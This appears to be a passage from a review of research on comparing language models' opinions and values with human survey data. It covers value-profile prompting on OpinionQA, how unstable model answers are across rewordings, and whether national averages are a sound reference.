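Kim and colleagues tested whether value profiles help predict opinions. They used 22 groups in OpinionQA, defined by characteristics such as region, income, political party and religion. For each group, they took 5% of the data and scored how strongly each answer expresses each value. They weighted the scores by how close HiVES places the answer to the value, and combined them into a profile. They then gave the profile to a language model, which predicted the group's most common answer to other questions.

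| Model | Prompt naming the group | Value profile | Modular Pluralism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 (32B) | 56.6% | 59.1% | 39.3% |
| Phi-4 (14B) | 51.2% | 55.7% | 43.2% |
| GLM-4 (32B) | 56.8% | 59.1% | 47.7% |

Modular Pluralism, an earlier method that uses a separately trained model for each community, did so much worse than a simple prompt naming the group that beating it means little. The comparison that matters is with the simple prompt, which the profile beat by two to five points.

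The gain varied by type of group. For Phi-4, the profile raised accuracy on religious groups from 44.5% to 57.4%, but lowered it on regional groups from 60.3% to 57.2%. GLM-4 also did worse with the profile on groups defined by region, education, ideology or party. A model can already infer a lot about supporters' opinions from a party's name, so a list of values may add little.

The profile also contains information from the group's real answers, which the simple prompt does not. A fairer baseline would be a prompt that names the group and includes some of those answers. Another would be a program that always predicts the most common answer among all Americans, since many groups probably share it.

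All 22 groups live in the United States and took part in the same survey programme, so the results don't show whether value profiles would help to predict opinions in Brazil or Japan. They also don't show how much HiVES contributes, because another part of the system scores how strongly each answer expresses a value. Replacing HiVES with its untrained base model would show what the embedding adds.

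### Are models' survey answers too unstable?

The most common objection to comparing models with surveys is that the models' answers depend on trivial details of the prompt. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) gave five then-leading models 180 questions that people in 15 countries had answered. They reversed the order of the answer options, or asked for the text of an option instead of its number. On a scale from 0 to 1, these changes often shifted the models' answers by more than 0.114, the standard deviation between countries.

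One experiment tested whether GPT-4o values lives in some countries more than in others. The model showed clear preferences between countries when it had to choose one side, but when it could also answer "no preference", it did so every time.

Telling the models to answer as people from a particular country didn't work well either. With a standard instruction, the models' answers were on average 6.1 times as far from human answers as the countries were from each other. Optimising the prompt on real survey answers lowered the ratio to 1.9.

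Part of this contrast probably comes from comparing a single respondent with averages. On a four-point scale, a model can change one answer by no less than a third of the scale, but an average over a thousand people can move by a hundredth. Real people are also far from their country's average. If individual answers within a country have a standard deviation of 0.3, a plausible figure for such questions, a typical citizen is about 1.9 times as far from the national averages as two countries are from each other. By that measure, the optimised prompt did about as well as a random citizen would, but the standard instruction did much worse.

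Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, measured the instability of 12 models on the ten questions behind the Inglehart-Welzel map. For each model and question, they calculated

noise-to-signal ratio = (spread over repeated runs + spread over rewordings) / spread between models

and treated a ratio above 1 as a failure. The ratio was above 1 in 49 of 117 cases. Changing the tone of the instructions from neutral to friendly or combative moved one model, Mistral 7B, by 2.4 units on the map, which is comparable to the distance between some countries. Another model, Qwen2.5 3B, moved by only 0.1. Two models refused to answer so many questions that the team couldn't place them on the map at all. Llama 3.1 8B, for instance, always declined the questions on homosexuality and abortion.

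The "signal" in this ratio is the difference between models, not between countries, so the ratio measures something narrower than its name suggests. Suppose a model's answers on a ten-point scale vary by 0.3 between runs and 0.9 between rewordings. If the models' average answers have a spread of 2, the ratio is 0.6 and the model passes. If the other models agree more closely and the spread is 1, the ratio is 1.2 and the same model fails, even though its answers are just as stable and may still be clearly different from those of most countries. Dividing by the spread between countries would test the claim that researchers usually want to make.

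The Western lean found in earlier studies held up. With neutral instructions, all ten models that could be placed on the map were in its self-expressive half, including four Chinese models, Yi-6B and three from the Qwen family. Nguyen and Ahmad conclude that the lean is real but that a single model's exact coordinates are unreliable. That seems right, and it limits what researchers can conclude from small gaps between models. Most of the models were small or dated from 2024, so newer ones may have more stable coordinates.

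Better procedures reduce some of the instability. Libovický recommends letting the model reason before it answers, taking dozens of random samples instead of only the most likely answer, and using several measures. When one Mistral model reasoned first and its answers were randomly sampled, its distance from American answers was 0.022, about the same as between Western countries. When only its most likely answers were used, the distance was 0.188, far more than between Germany and Iran.

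A model can also match a population's average answers without matching how those answers are linked. For example, people who want religion to play a larger role in society are more likely to say that mothers of young children should stay at home. Libovický compared these links in models and people. The Mistral set-up that best matched American averages had a distance of 1.62 on this measure, while human populations were 0.64 to 0.95 apart. The model's answers were too tightly linked, as if everyone in the simulated country gave one of a few fixed sets of answers.

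Khan and colleagues write that their results don't make such evaluations "fundamentally invalid". The objection also applies only to models' answers. Human survey data remain a usable reference for a detector that reads newspapers or speeches, because the detector doesn't need to be prompted with survey questions. The objection is more serious for UniVaR, because its test uses models' answers to questions that mostly come from surveys. If rewording a question moves an answer's vector as far as changing the language does, the distances between model-language pairs will be unreliable.

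### Do national averages hide too much?

National averages can also mislead because people within a country differ greatly. In Re3Culture, the Schwartz scores of demographic groups within a culture differed by 0.306 on average, nearly as much as scores differed between the four cultures (0.354). A model that matches the Japanese average could still be wrong about older people in Japan.

Small samples inflate the first figure. If individual scores have a standard deviation of 0.9, two groups of 30 people from the same population would differ by about 0.19 by chance, but groups of 190 would differ by only about 0.07. Some of the demographic groups must be small, because Japan and South Korea have 186 participants each. The real differences between demographic groups are therefore probably smaller than those between cultures, though not negligible.

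*Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation* (2026) uses World Values Survey data to defend grouping people by country. It compares groups that differ in one characteristic, using a measure that is 0 when both groups' answers have the same distribution. Groups that differed in country had an average difference of 0.478, compared with 0.288 for education, 0.281 for income, 0.272 for age and 0.214 for gender. Chance probably raises all these figures, but the gap between country and the other characteristics is large.

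This seems to conflict with the finding that country explains only 2–12% of the variation in individuals' values. Part of the explanation is that the World Values Survey includes questions on subjects such as religion and abortion, on which countries differ more than on basic values. Small differences can also add up over many questions.

Suppose two countries' average answers to each question differ by 0.4 standard deviations, so that country explains about 4% of the variation. Guessing a person's country from one answer would be right 58% of the time. With unrelated answers to 40 such questions, the guess would be right about 90% of the time. Real answers are related, so combining them would improve the guess less, but the improvement helps explain how PLURAL's classifier could identify a respondent's country from all their answers with 89% accuracy.

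Although country is a reasonable label for a population, it is a poor predictor of what one person thinks about one issue. A sensible test would compare the whole distribution of answers and report results for groups within the country. It would also include people from another country as a baseline, to show whether the method has captured anything specific to the country it is meant to describe.

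Even a comparison with the full distribution of answers depends on the survey working the same way everywhere. Researchers call this measurement invariance, and *People Are Not Just Their Countries* describes a continuing debate about it. If people in one country avoid the ends of a scale, they will seem to hold more moderate values than they do, and a model that copies their answers will reproduce this habit along with their values.
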